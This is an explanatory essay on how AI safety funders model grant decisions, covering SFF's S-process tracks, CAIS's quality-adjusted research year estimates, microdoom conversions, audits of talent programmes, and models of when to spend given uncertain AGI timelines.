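The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected the Freedom Track to direct $2 million to $4 million in 2025. Its three recommenders ended up with an average of $4.7 million each, compared with $2.5 million on the Main Track and $0.6 million on the Fairness Track. At least $2.2 million of the Freedom Track's money went to applicants who hadn't asked that track to consider them, and the fund says that the tracks had become less meaningful. An applicant's chances seem to depend heavily on which recommenders Tallinn defers to.

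A few of the larger recommendations show how differently the tracks could treat the same organisation.

| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,500,000 |
| Palisade Research | $477,000 | $441,000 | $0 | $216,000 | $1,133,000 |
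| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |

FAR AI, which does AI safety research, got almost three quarters of its money from the synthetic mean, although that simulated recommender directed only a tenth of the total. Several people probably rated FAR AI fairly highly without making it their first choice. MIRI was in the opposite position, and its total was 30 times the $54,000 it got in 2024. The Main Track's low figure for MIRI may not reflect a low opinion, because two of that track's recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI and would have had a conflict of interest.

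The curves also show where more money would have gone. For *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), Survival and Flourishing Fund staff reran the round once with an extra $5 million and once with an extra $15 million. METR, which evaluates the dangerous capabilities of AI models, would get $220,000 of the first $5 million and another $990,000 of the next $10 million. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, would get $780,000 and then another $170,000. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI wasn't on the list of recommendations but would get $360,000 of the first $5 million. The $15 million figures are less reliable because Tallinn's curves didn't extend that far, so staff had to extrapolate them.

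Tallinn doesn't seem to hold himself to the advance estimates. The totals in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* show that every round from the second half of 2022 through 2024 also exceeded its estimate. When a round attracts more good applications than expected, he can apparently add money instead of raising the standard for funding.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated a 2026 budget of $20 million to $40 million. It planned to announce the main results in September and the rest in November, but the 2025 allocation is the latest published. About 30% of the budget is for three new rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own recommenders. A charity in the animal welfare round doesn't compete with AI safety groups, because Tallinn fixed the approximate budgets before anyone drew a marginal value curve.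 Coefficient Giving's separate budgets for broad areas have the same effect.

### What the curves hide

Suppose X's work helps only if very capable AI arrives soon, and Y's only if it arrives late. The value of the first $1,000 given to either is then the probability of the scenario in which its work helps times the value of the money in that scenario. Ana and Ben might therefore disagree about X and Y because they assign different probabilities to the scenarios, or because they value the money differently within them.

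| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| **They disagree about timing** | | |
| Probability that AI arrives soon | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Value to X if it arrives soon | 16 | 16 |
| Value to Y if it arrives late | 16 | 16 |
| **They disagree about the applicants** | | |
| Probability that AI arrives soon | 50% | 50% |
| Value to X if it arrives soon | 20 | 4 |
| Value to Y if it arrives late | 12 | 28 |

Both cases produce the same curves, starting at 10 and 6 for Ana and at 2 and 14 for Ben, but Tallinn should respond to them differently. If the recommenders disagree about timing, he can replace their forecasts with his own. If he used a probability of 50%, both curves would start at 8, and X would get $200,000 and Y $400,000. If they disagree about the applicants, a better forecast doesn't help, and somebody has to look at X and Y again. A disagreement about timing also shifts the curves of many other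 applicants, so it can affect the round much more than any single comparison suggests.

Recommenders can explain their reasons in meetings, but the final numbers don't include them. The app could ask for a separate curve and a probability for each scenario. With two scenarios, recommenders would have to provide twice as many curves, and they already have time only to skim many of the applications.

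The published grants are also a poor measure of disagreement, because a recommender can value an organisation and still give it nothing if a colleague has already funded it. Ana would give Y $308,000 on her own, but only $8,000 once Ben has contributed. Of the 88 recommendations on the 2025 list, 33 got money from only one of the three tracks and nine got money from all three, not counting the synthetic mean. This small overlap may understate how much the recommenders agree.

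The fund can recommend a grant that some recommenders publicly oppose, because it prefers projects that at least one person is excited about to projects that everyone finds acceptable. In 2025, at least two recommenders publicly opposed the grant to Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, and it still got a recommendation of $667,000. Zig Zag Technology drew one public objection, and two recommenders publicly objected to the Charter Cities Institute in 2024.

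That preference tends to select overestimates. Suppose twelve recommenders estimate a grant that would really remove 1 microdoom, and their independent errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. Their average will be close to 1, but the highest of the twelve estimates will average about 1.8. A process that follows the most enthusiastic person will therefore fund some weak projects that happened to impress somebody. A good defense of the process is that the enthusiast may be the only person who has studied the application, so averaging would mix one informed estimate with eleven based on a skim. This defense is weaker when other recommenders have looked closely and think the grant does harm, because they can't use their own curves to cancel someone else's grant and have to persuade that person or Tallinn instead.

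Speculation grants also show how much evaluators can disagree. In 2024, a machine intelligence and ethics lab at the Australian National University received a $480,000 advance. The recommenders later thought it should get $32,000 in total. The lab kept the larger amount, as applicants do in such cases. Across the 2025 round, advances exceeded the final recommendations by $0.59 million.

When a volunteer advances money for a grant that the S-process later values highly, the volunteer's budget grows. This rewards volunteers for predicting what the recommenders will think, whether or not the recommenders are right. If both groups share a mistaken view of AI timelines, the volunteers who share it most closely will gain budget. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 announcement compares earlier curves with what the grantees later achieved. Recommenders are free to publish both their first and final curves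 if they protect colleagues' anonymity and applicants' privacy. Outsiders could then check how much the meetings changed recommenders' minds and whose early enthusiasm was justified.

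## Models that convert money into researchers and research

A training course affects the risk of catastrophe only through research that its participants may do years later. Some modellers therefore estimate how much research a programme produces and don't go on to estimate its effect on the risk. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a nonprofit that does safety research and tries to bring more people into the field. In July 2023 it published models of this kind for seven programmes with that aim, four for students and three for working researchers.

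CAIS considered measuring the programmes in basis points of existential risk, but that would have needed strong assumptions about how research reduces the risk, which can't be tested with alumni records. The drawback of counting technical research instead is that other work earns no credit, so a course that produced ten excellent directors of safety organisations would score zero. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* argues that the field is shorter of people to do advocacy and run organisations than of researchers.

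### The quality-adjusted research year

CAIS measures research in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work has to be on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop manipulated inputs from fooling a model.

Other work counts for more or less. A professor's year counts ten times as much as a scientist's, and an engineer's or PhD student's a tenth as much. CAIS gives a weight of 10 to research on trojans (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), up to 100 to some other topics, and 0 to topics it considers of limited relevance. The formula in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* is

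QARYs per participant = job weight × ability × ∫ (hours × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI) dt,

with the integral running over 60 years. The modeller works this out with and without the programme, multiplies the difference by the number of participants, and divides by the cost in millions of dollars.

The simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, who would start in two years and work until year 60. With the programme they would work on adversarial robustness, and without it on something irrelevant. Each student adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the programme adds 11.6, or 58 per $1 million.

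That example leaves out the time discount. CAIS treats research done a year from now as worth 20% less than research done today. At that rate, the 58-year career is worth 2.9 years of present research, so the programme's score falls from 58 to 2.9. For a student who does a PhD first and starts in year 8, the career is worth about nine months of present research.

### Undergraduate stipends, step by step

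One of the real programmes paid stipends to undergraduates and connected them with safety research projects. CAIS built up its estimate in stages.

| Stage | QARYs added | Change | QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of students, other inputs as in the simple example | 28 | – | 560 |
| Chances of getting each kind of research job, and job weights | 130 | × 4.6 | 2,600 |
| Ability and relevance of the research | 900 | × 6.9 | 18,000 |
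| Productivity, leaving AI, and the time discount | 17 | ÷ 53 | 340 |

At 1.16 QARYs per student, the first row implies about 24 students at a cost of $2,000 each. The second step raises the total because some of the students may become professors. The change in the third step comes almost entirely from relevance, since CAIS assumed the students would be about average in ability. The last step removes 98% of the benefit, mostly because so much of the research is far in the future.

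### The ranking

CAIS used the same method for three events aimed at working researchers, two of them held at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. It also modelled two cheaper or better-targeted versions of these events, and two baselines in which a funder pays a very able researcher to switch to research on trojans.

| Programme | Aimed at | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
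| NeurIPS ML Safety Social | Professionals | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Power aversion prize (hypothetical) | Professionals | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Cheaper workshop (hypothetical) | Professionals | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop | Professionals | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize contest | Professionals | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate stipends | Students | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
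| Baseline: one scientist for a year | – | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | Students | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Baseline: one PhD student for five years | – | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | Students | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | Students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The scientist baseline counts one person's work in one year as 84 research years. It assumes the scientist is ten times as able as average and the topic is ten times as relevant. Multiplying these gives 100, which small adjustments for timing and productivity reduce to 84.

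A $5,200 social ranks first, at about 6,000 times the cost-effectiveness of Atlas. CAIS's rough attendance figure counted people who stayed for more than five minutes. Another reader went through the code and found that the social's value came from making attendees' research 25% more relevant on average, or about half a QARY per person. The reader reasonably thought this was a surprisingly large effect for a social.

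A party can't absorb much money, which is partly why CAIS didn't conclude that funders should pay only for parties. Returns can fall quickly as spending rises. CAIS's real workshop spent $75,000 more on awards than its hypothetical one and produced 110 more QARYs. That is about 1,500 QARYs per extra $1 million, less than half the real workshop's average.

### Which inputs move the ranking

The relevance assigned to a research topic affects the results most. The power aversion prize is a copy of the Trojan Detection Challenge with $15,000 less in awards and a topic relevance of 100 instead of 10, and it produces 19 times as many QARYs. CAIS acknowledged that two plausible views about relevance could produce results that differ by a factor of 1,000.

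The discount rate changes every score a lot but has little effect on the rankings among student programmes and among professional ones, because student programmes all produce their benefits late and professional ones early. The student group is an exception because it includes PhD students, who will publish soon. It ranks first among the student programmes at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones.

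The choice between the two groups can depend on the discount. Under CAIS's default, one research year today is worth as much as six research years eight years from now, when a current third-year undergraduate might finish a PhD. For someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year, a research year today is worth only 0.23 of a research year eight years from now. Switching from the first view to the second makes the student's future work 26 times as valuable relative to work done today.

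CAIS defended its 20% by arguing that research fields tend to grow exponentially at first, so starting a field a year earlier makes it larger in every later year. It also thought 30% was plausible. The opposing view is that the best safety research requires more advanced models to study.

Other inputs mattered less. For example, CAIS changed fixed costs by a factor of about three and job prospects by about a third. Most of the student results barely changed on a logarithmic scale. But these tests only replaced one guess with another. CAIS says most assumptions came "second-hand following a short moment of thought", and the organisers of Atlas were too busy to discuss theirs.

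### From a research year to a change in risk

The usual way to estimate how much risk a year of one researcher's work removes is to guess how much the whole field removes and divide by the number of people in it.

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* does this in three ways, taking the field's size as 350 people. The first assumes that 100,000 people would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, with diminishing returns along the way. A formula that reproduces the published result is

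risk removed by n people = 20% × ln(1 + n) / ln(1 + 100,000).

The next person to join removes 49 microdooms. The formula also implies that the first 350 people have already removed 10 percentage points of risk, half of what 100,000 people could remove.

The second model takes that 10-point reduction as given and assumes that a tenth of the people account for 90% of it. The mean is 0.10/350, or 286 microdooms per person, but the median person removes only 31. The third model assumes that growing from 350 people to 10,000 would remove 10 points, with each added person removing the same amount, about 10 microdooms.

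The post concludes that each additional professional removes at least one microdoom, worth $40 million if 8,000 lives are valued at $5,000 each. All three models assume that the field removes, or could remove, a tenth or a fifth of the total probability of doom. The figure of 286 is also an average, not a marginal effect.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* pointed out that the field would keep growing, which lowers the value of each member. A later estimate put the field at 1,100 people, and at that size the first model gives 16 microdooms instead of 49.

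Another commenter cited an argument Holden Karnofsky made while at GiveWell against taking expected-value estimates literally. The rougher an estimate is, the more a reader should adjust it towards their prior belief. Suppose a reader's prior guess is 0.1 microdooms per career, give or take a factor of 10, and the model's estimate of 49 is uncertain by a factor of 100. Weighting the two by their precision on a logarithmic scale gives a central estimate of about 0.35.

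### The career calculator

Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, tried to find a minimum instead. He was a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania choosing between safety research and starting a company to give the profits away, and he built the calculator with help from Claude. Its main inputs, as first published, were:

- a 0.75% probability of AI catastrophe;
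- a 5% relative cut in that risk for each doubling of all safety research done so far, which he took to be about 15,000 researcher-years;
- 1.7 quality-adjusted years of research from a new graduate before very capable AI arrives;
- a 30% allowance for the chance that somebody equally good would have taken the job;
- about 90 billion present and future people at stake;
- $4,000 to save a life through GiveWell's charities.

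Adding 1.7 years to 15,000 is 0.000164 of a doubling, so the career removes

0.0075 × 0.05 × 0.000164 × 0.3 = 1.8 × 10⁻⁸

of risk, or 0.018 microdooms. Multiplying by 90 billion people gives about 1,660 lives, worth $6.6 million in donations to GiveWell. The published result is $13.6 million. The 90 billion already includes a 50% chance that the catastrophe isn't permanent, and leaving that out would roughly close the gap. After allowing for the effect of advanced AI on GiveWell's own work, Hazem put the break-even donation at $5.1 million a year.

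In May 2026, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety told Hazem that the 0.75% he had attributed to the group should have been 25%. The correction makes the career's estimated value 33 times as high, at 0.61 microdooms. Hazem left the article unchanged apart from a warning that other numbers might be wrong, and now endorses it only as an example of what sceptical assumptions imply.

The 5% per doubling has even less behind it. It came from a forum comment, and Hazem said that nobody had measured it.

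Several commenters thought he had made the wrong comparison. A donor could fund AI safety instead of GiveWell, and would then need to give far less than $5.1 million a year to do as much good as the career. The calculator is therefore of little use to a funder deciding whether to train a researcher or hire one.

A more basic objection is that the work may not help at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote that the whole difficulty is making the effect positive, because even useless work distracts people and exaggerated claims of progress reassure them. Michael Dickens thought that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell. A commenter on the earlier *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* raised a similar worry, quoting the suggestion that warnings about AI had sped up its development.

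Hazem proposed a 90% chance that research lowers the risk and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by the same proportion. That would reduce his result by only a fifth. With chances of 51% and 49%, roughly the balance implied by Rethink Priorities' scores for its AI fund, the reduction would be 98%. Dickens thought a better input was less important than a theory of why earlier work had backfired and how to keep that from happening again.

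### When the conversion outweighs the ranking

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* gives low and middle estimates of the field's effect, so it is useful for converting CAIS's results. In the low case, 10,000 researchers work for 20 years and have a 1% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point. That is 100 microdooms from 200,000 researcher-years, or 0.0005 per researcher-year. In the middle case, 2,500 researchers work for five years and have a 50% chance of lowering the risk by five percentage points. That is 25,000 microdooms from 12,500 researcher-years, or 2 per researcher-year.

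A year of safety research is worth more than one QARY. An average scientist working on trojans produces about ten QARYs a year, so the two cases come to 0.00005 and 0.2 microdooms per QARY.

| Programme | QARYs per $1M | Cost per microdoom, low case | Cost per microdoom, middle case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate stipends | 340 | $59M | $15,000 |
| Student group | 140 | $143M | $36,000 |
| MLSS | 19 | $1,050M | $260,000 |

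The stipends produce 18 times as many QARYs per dollar as MLSS, but the two conversions differ by a factor of 4,000. A funder who accepts the middle case would pay for MLSS at Linch's comfortable price of $1 million per microdoom. A funder who accepts the low case would reject even the stipends and get more per dollar from malaria nets, which save 8,000 lives for about $33 million.

The order within each column stays the same, so a funder who has already decided to spend on student programmes could ignore the conversion if a QARY from each programme removed the same amount of risk. The stipends rank above the student group by a factor of 2.4, but that order would reverse if the student group's members did work that removed three times as much risk per QARY. CAIS's relevance weights are supposed to capture such differences, but they range from 0 to 100 and rest on its own opinion, so people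 could plausibly disagree about them by a factor of three.

### Do the programmes change careers?

CAIS itself suggested that future assessments compare participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group.

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a 2026 audit, separates two questions: whether the participant would have found a safety job anyway, and whether the employer would have hired someone just as good. If either is true, the programme has moved a person around instead of adding one. None of the audited programmes had published anything on the second question. The closest evidence came from 80,000 Hours, which counted 15 placements in which an organisation hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering.

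Accounting for the two questions can greatly reduce a result. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, has advertised that 25% of its graduates find impactful roles within six months. If 20% of the people it narrowly turned away also did so (an invented figure), 100 places would add five careers rather than 25. Multiplying by Hazem's 30% allowance for replacement reduces that to 1.5.

Survey-based estimates also vary widely. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimated how many of the camp's participants became safety researchers because of it. The rate was 1.6% (4 of 249) if no one who ignored the survey did. The assessor considered 7.9% the most reasonable of several estimates and expected 5–10% in future. A 100-person camp costing $300,000 would spend $30,000 to $60,000 per new researcher at the expected rates, or $188,000 at 1.6%.

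MATS, a large programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, has also relied on its alumni's opinions. In a survey from about 2024, 78% said their publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without MATS, and 10% said MATS had brought it forward by more than six months. Ryan Kidd of MATS said in the discussion of the audit that the programme mainly tries to speed people up. Under CAIS's discount rate, getting the same research six months sooner makes it about 12% more valuable, a much smaller gain than adding a researcher.

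ML4Good, which runs training camps, responded to the audit by publishing its own assessment, which included a survey response rate and a full cost per outcome. The assessment also lacked a comparison group, though ML4Good planned to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

The audit's proposed test compares applicants who just got in with those who just missed. An ML4Good worker warned that this could miss most of the benefit, because the best three participants in a group of 15 often matter more than the other 12 together, and nobody like them gets rejected. Random selection among strong applicants would solve that problem, but Kidd objected that mentors choose their own fellows and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. In a separate 2025 discussion under *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Claire Zabel noted that research areas can go in and out of fashion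 within a few years, so cost-effectiveness estimates quickly go out of date. Comparing past applicants avoids most of the wait for results, because a programme already knows who narrowly missed a place and can look up what they do now.

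## Models that spread spending across early and late arrival of advanced AI

Training programmes produce results slowly, and advanced AI may arrive before they do. A funder therefore has to decide when to spend as well as what to spend on. Money spent now can help whether advanced AI arrives early or late, but saving it could earn a return and pay for more work later. The savings may be useless, though, if advanced AI arrives before they are spent.

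### A model with two dates

Suppose a funder spends a share x of its budget now and saves the rest, which grows by half before the next chance to spend it. With probability p, advanced AI arrives before that chance and the savings do no good. Returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of spending adds the same benefit. The funder chooses x to maximise

p·ln(x) + (1 − p)·ln(x + 1.5(1 − x)).

If AI comes early, only the share already spent, x, has any effect. If it comes late, the funder also spends the savings, which have grown to 1.5(1 − x), for a total of 1.5 − 0.5x. If p is the probability of early arrival, moving a dollar from savings to present spending gains p/x from the early case and loses 0.5(1 − p)/(1.5 − 0.5x) from the late one. Setting the two equal gives x = 3p, so a funder who gives early arrival a 10% chance should spend 30% now, and one who gives it a 30% chance should spend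 90%. At a probability of one in three or higher, the funder should spend everything now.

The best share to spend now is larger than p because money spent now still helps if AI comes late, and the funder loses only the growth on that money. If savings multiply by a factor G instead of 1.5, the best share is p·G/(G − 1).

How fast savings grow depends partly on AI. *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI* models households that compete for wealth because it will give them control of AI labour, and finds that one-year interest rates could rise from about 3% to 10–16%. The table assumes that each rate lasts for five years.

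| Growth of savings | Spend now if p = 0.1 | If p = 0.25 | If p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| By half (8.5% a year) | 30% | 75% | 100% |
| 10% a year | 26% | 66% | 100% |
| 16% a year | 19% | 48% | 100% |
| Tenfold | 11% | 28% | 67% |
| A hundredfold | 10% | 25% | 61% |

Higher growth favours saving, but the share never falls below p, however large the return.

That floor comes from the logarithm, which makes spending nothing infinitely bad in the early case. The floor disappears if the model also counts work that funders have already paid for. If past spending equals a fifth of today's budget and still helps, the 30% falls to 16%.

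### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a much fuller version in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) They treat everyone who funds AI safety as one funder, which decides each year how much to spend on research and how much on influence. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence is control over how companies develop AI, through personal contacts or law.

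With M for money, R for research, I for influence, and x_R and x_I for yearly spending on the last two, their default inputs give

change in M = r·M − x_R − x_I

change in R = x_R^0.3 − 0.03·R

change in I = c·x_I^0.2·I^0.3 − 0.25·I.

The return r starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. With an exponent of 0.3, doubling a year's research spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research. Influence fades much faster than research, losing half its value in 2.8 years. It also gets more expensive as other groups compete for it, with the factor c falling from 1 in 2015 to 0.6 in 2022 and eventually to 0.02.

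Research and influence combine into "preparedness", S, in a formula that lets a funder partly replace one with the other. The chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness,

Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))),

where l sets how steep the curve is and S₀ is the preparedness that gives a 50% chance. The funder maximises the average of Q over all possible arrival dates, weighted by their probabilities and discounted by 2% a year for other disasters that could make the work pointless. A reader commenting on the forum copy of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought 2% was much too high.

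A program then searches for the best schedule but doesn't always find it. The table gives the average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean a 25%, 10% and 4% chance of success, respectively, if AGI had arrived in 2022.

| Difficulty | AGI median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
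| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

(The ranges are there because the write-up gives slightly different figures in different places.)

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year at the time. Compared with spending a flat 4% a year, the best schedule raised the discounted chance of success by 39% in the medium case with a 2030 median, but by less than 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median. Both figures are percentages of the chance of success under the flat schedule.

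Greater difficulty speeds up spending when AGI is close and slows it down when AGI is far away, because the chance of success follows an S-curve as preparedness increases. An extra unit of preparedness adds 6.5 times as much to the chance of success when that chance is 50% as when it is 4%, so a funder who starts at 4% gets little from its first spending. If AGI is decades away, the funder can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve, but if AGI is due in a few years, it has to start spending immediately.

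In an extreme case, saving is optimal in the model even when AGI will probably arrive by 2030. This requires a starting chance of success of 0.1%, a low discount rate and research that can largely replace influence. The funder saves for the less likely worlds in which AGI arrives late because it can do little in the others. This strategy is never optimal in the two-date model, where returns are logarithmic and the first dollars are therefore always the most valuable.

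### Which inputs moved the rates

The model has about 40 inputs. Cook supplied the estimates and said he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more".

The growth rate of savings was one of the shakiest assumptions. Cook put the money committed to effective altruism at $32.3 billion, but $17 billion of that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed within weeks of publication. Without his fortune, the total had grown from $10 billion in 2015 by about 6% a year, not the 20% that Cook assumed. Cook and Corlouer had also tried 5% growth, which lowered the recommended spending rate but left it above what funders were actually spending.

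A higher discount rate or more slowly diminishing returns raised present spending. So did a larger starting budget, because it lets a funder move straight to the steep part of the curve. Spending also rose when research was highly parallel, so many people could work at once, and when it was highly serial, so each step had to wait for the last. The serial result surprised Cook and Corlouer, who left it for later work.

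In Cook and Corlouer's model, adding 10%, or $400 million, to the starting budget raises the discounted chance of success from 31.7% to 33.2%. If success means avoiding existential catastrophe, that is 15,000 microdooms at about $27,000 each, about 1/37 of the price Linch was comfortable paying in 2021. But Cook and Corlouer tell users to enter their beliefs about a world in which the outcome depends on what funders do, so someone with only 20% credence in that world has to multiply the price by five.

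The model includes a "fire alarm", a warning shortly before AGI arrives, after which the funder can spend a tenth of its money in six months. Cook and Corlouer found that the alarm raised the chance of success by 36%, but this result deserves little weight. They used an exponent of 0.3 for research spending before the alarm and 0.05 after it, and with two different exponents the comparison between early and late spending depends on the unit of money. If research spending is $400 million a year, counting in millions gives 400^0.3 = 6.03 units before the alarm and 400^0.05 = 1.35 after it, so late spending is 22% as productive. Counting in billions gives 0.76 and 0.96, so late spending is 26% more productive. (This ignores the effect of existing research, which has the same problem.)

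Cook later replaced the single estimates with ranges and looked for spending rules that do well across many random draws. The best constant rate was 4–6% of capital a year. If the rate could change once, the best schedule was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He warned that he had used few samples. These rates are well below most of those in the table, but above what funders were spending.

Spending in this model also can't delay AGI, but Cook and Corlouer doubted that including such delays would change much. A model of a different decision gives some support for this view. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks how an AI company should divide its computing power among safety research, research that makes AI more capable, and customers. Taking computing power from capability research slows progress and gives safety research more time. Yet in the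 model, early safety work that took computing power only from customers cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also slowed capability research.

### Putting a forecast into the models

At 8.5% a year, savings take about five years to grow by half, so p in the two-date model can stand for the chance that advanced AI arrives within five years. *Non-AI grantmakers should be pricing in AGI timelines more*, a forum post from August 2026, uses a range of 25% to 60% for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a very large scale. The other rows of the table start from 2022 and come from a log-normal curve fitted to two dates from each forecast, the same method Cook and Corlouer use.

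| Forecast | Chance within five years | Two-date model spends | Roughly, per year | Cook and Corlouer, medium difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI median 2050 | 3% | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| AGI median 2040 | 12% | 37% | 9% | 12% |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 14–20% | 43–60% | 11–17% | – |
| AGI median 2030 | 25% | 75% | 24% | 30% |
| 2026 post, low end | 25% | 75% | 24% | – |
| 2026 post, high end | 60% | 100% | all of it | – |

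The two models give similar rates for the 2030 and 2040 medians, although one has three inputs and the other about 40.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 75% by 2072. A curve through the first two dates gives a 14% chance of AGI within five years, and a curve through the last two gives 20%. The recommended spending therefore ranges from 43% of the budget with the first curve to 60% with the second.

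The forecasts also refer to different events. AGI might exist for some time before it transforms the economy, and the model should use the date when safety money stops helping, which isn't quite either of these. If AGI follows the curve with a 2030 median but safety money stays useful for three years afterwards, the chance that money becomes useless within five years drops from 25% to about 2%, and the share to spend drops from 75% to 7%. The drop is this steep partly because a log-normal curve gives AGI almost no chance of arriving in the first two years. Even so, anyone who copies a published median into a spending model should check which event it refers to.

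In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) estimated how much a funder loses by believing the wrong forecast. A funder that is nearly certain of medium timelines raises its expected success by 40% if it switches to short timelines and adjusts its spending to match. Switching from short to medium raises it by 20%. In the two-date model, expecting AI too late is also worse than expecting it too early, but the difference is smaller. Spending 30% when the right share is 90% is as bad as losing 14% of the budget, while spending 90% when the right share is 30% is as bad as losing 11%.

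A donor can also avoid choosing between early and late arrival of advanced AI. Michael Dickens, who helped build Rethink Priorities' 2023 tool, describes a rule for this in *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines*. He wants to give the same amount every year until the singularity, after which he thinks his money won't matter, but he doesn't know when it will come. A donor with $1 million who plans for ten years would give $100,000 a year, ignoring investment returns. That leaves $600,000 unspent if the singularity comes after four years, and nothing to give in the last five years if it comes after 15.

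### Is money useless once AI arrives?

In the Cross-Cause Fund's FAQ, Rethink Priorities suggests as a rule of thumb that donors give "at least 2-8% over the entire period before TAI", where TAI is transformative AI. If TAI is ten years away, a donor with $1 million would give at least $20,000 to $80,000 in total, or an average of $2,000 to $8,000 a year. A donor who gave away 5% of their remaining money each year, in line with Cook's robust rate, would give away 40% over the same ten years, ignoring growth.

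The rule is for donors to all causes, and Rethink Priorities advises those concerned about AI safety to give more now. It also advises giving more now if TAI is unlikely in the next decade, and raising donations later if it hasn't arrived. Rethink Priorities expects TAI to bring large investment returns and new things to fund, so a donor who thinks it is near has a reason to wait. But it warns that markets can crash, governments may seize the gains, and donors may lose their motivation. The two-date model implies the opposite, that a funder should spend faster when AI is close.

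The two-date model can include this disagreement. Let k be how much good a saved dollar does after an early arrival, including any investment gains, relative to a dollar spent now. For k below 1, the best share becomes 3p − (1 − p)·k/(1 − k), limited to between 0 and 1.

| Value of a saved dollar after early arrival (k) | Spend now if p = 0.1 | If p = 0.3 | If p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 90% | 100% |
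| 0.1 | 20% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 67% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

With a 30% chance of early arrival, a funder should save everything if a saved dollar would still do 56% as much good as a dollar spent today. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson suggest that investors who take transformative AI seriously could plausibly make 10 to 100 times their money. After a tenfold return, each dollar would have to do only 5.6% as much good as a dollar spent today. They argue that AGI isn't a hard deadline for giving, and that donors should spend most of their money during the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. An older post, *If slow-takeoff AGI is somewhat likely, don't give now*, also favoured saving if AI progress is gradual.

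Dickens's earlier work on AI safety spending shows how much the results depend on k. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety*, which gives some value to money left over after AGI, the best spending rate never exceeded 5% a year, even with aggressive timelines. In an earlier draft that gave this money no value, the best share to spend each decade was much larger, and sometimes it was everything.

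*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) is the most direct reply to MacAskill, who had estimated in a draft that a large donor might give 5% of its current budget before the end of 2029. Carol N put the figure at 30–50%. She accepted that AI investments could do extremely well, but expected the total money available for philanthropy to grow even faster, because future donors who take AI seriously already own shares in AI companies. A saved dollar might become ten, but far more money would then be available for the same grants. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, added in the comments that money spent late has little leverage.

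These recommendations are easier to compare as yearly rates.

| Recommendation | As stated | Roughly, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, all causes | At least 2–8% before TAI | 0.2–0.8% if TAI is ten years away |
| MacAskill's draft, large donors | 5% by the end of 2029 | 1.5% |
| Cook's robust rate, AI safety | 4–6% a year | 4–6% |
| Carol N, large donors | 30–50% by the end of 2029 | 10–18% |

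Part of the spread comes from the different causes, but MacAskill and Carol N advise the same donors and disagree by a factor of six to ten.

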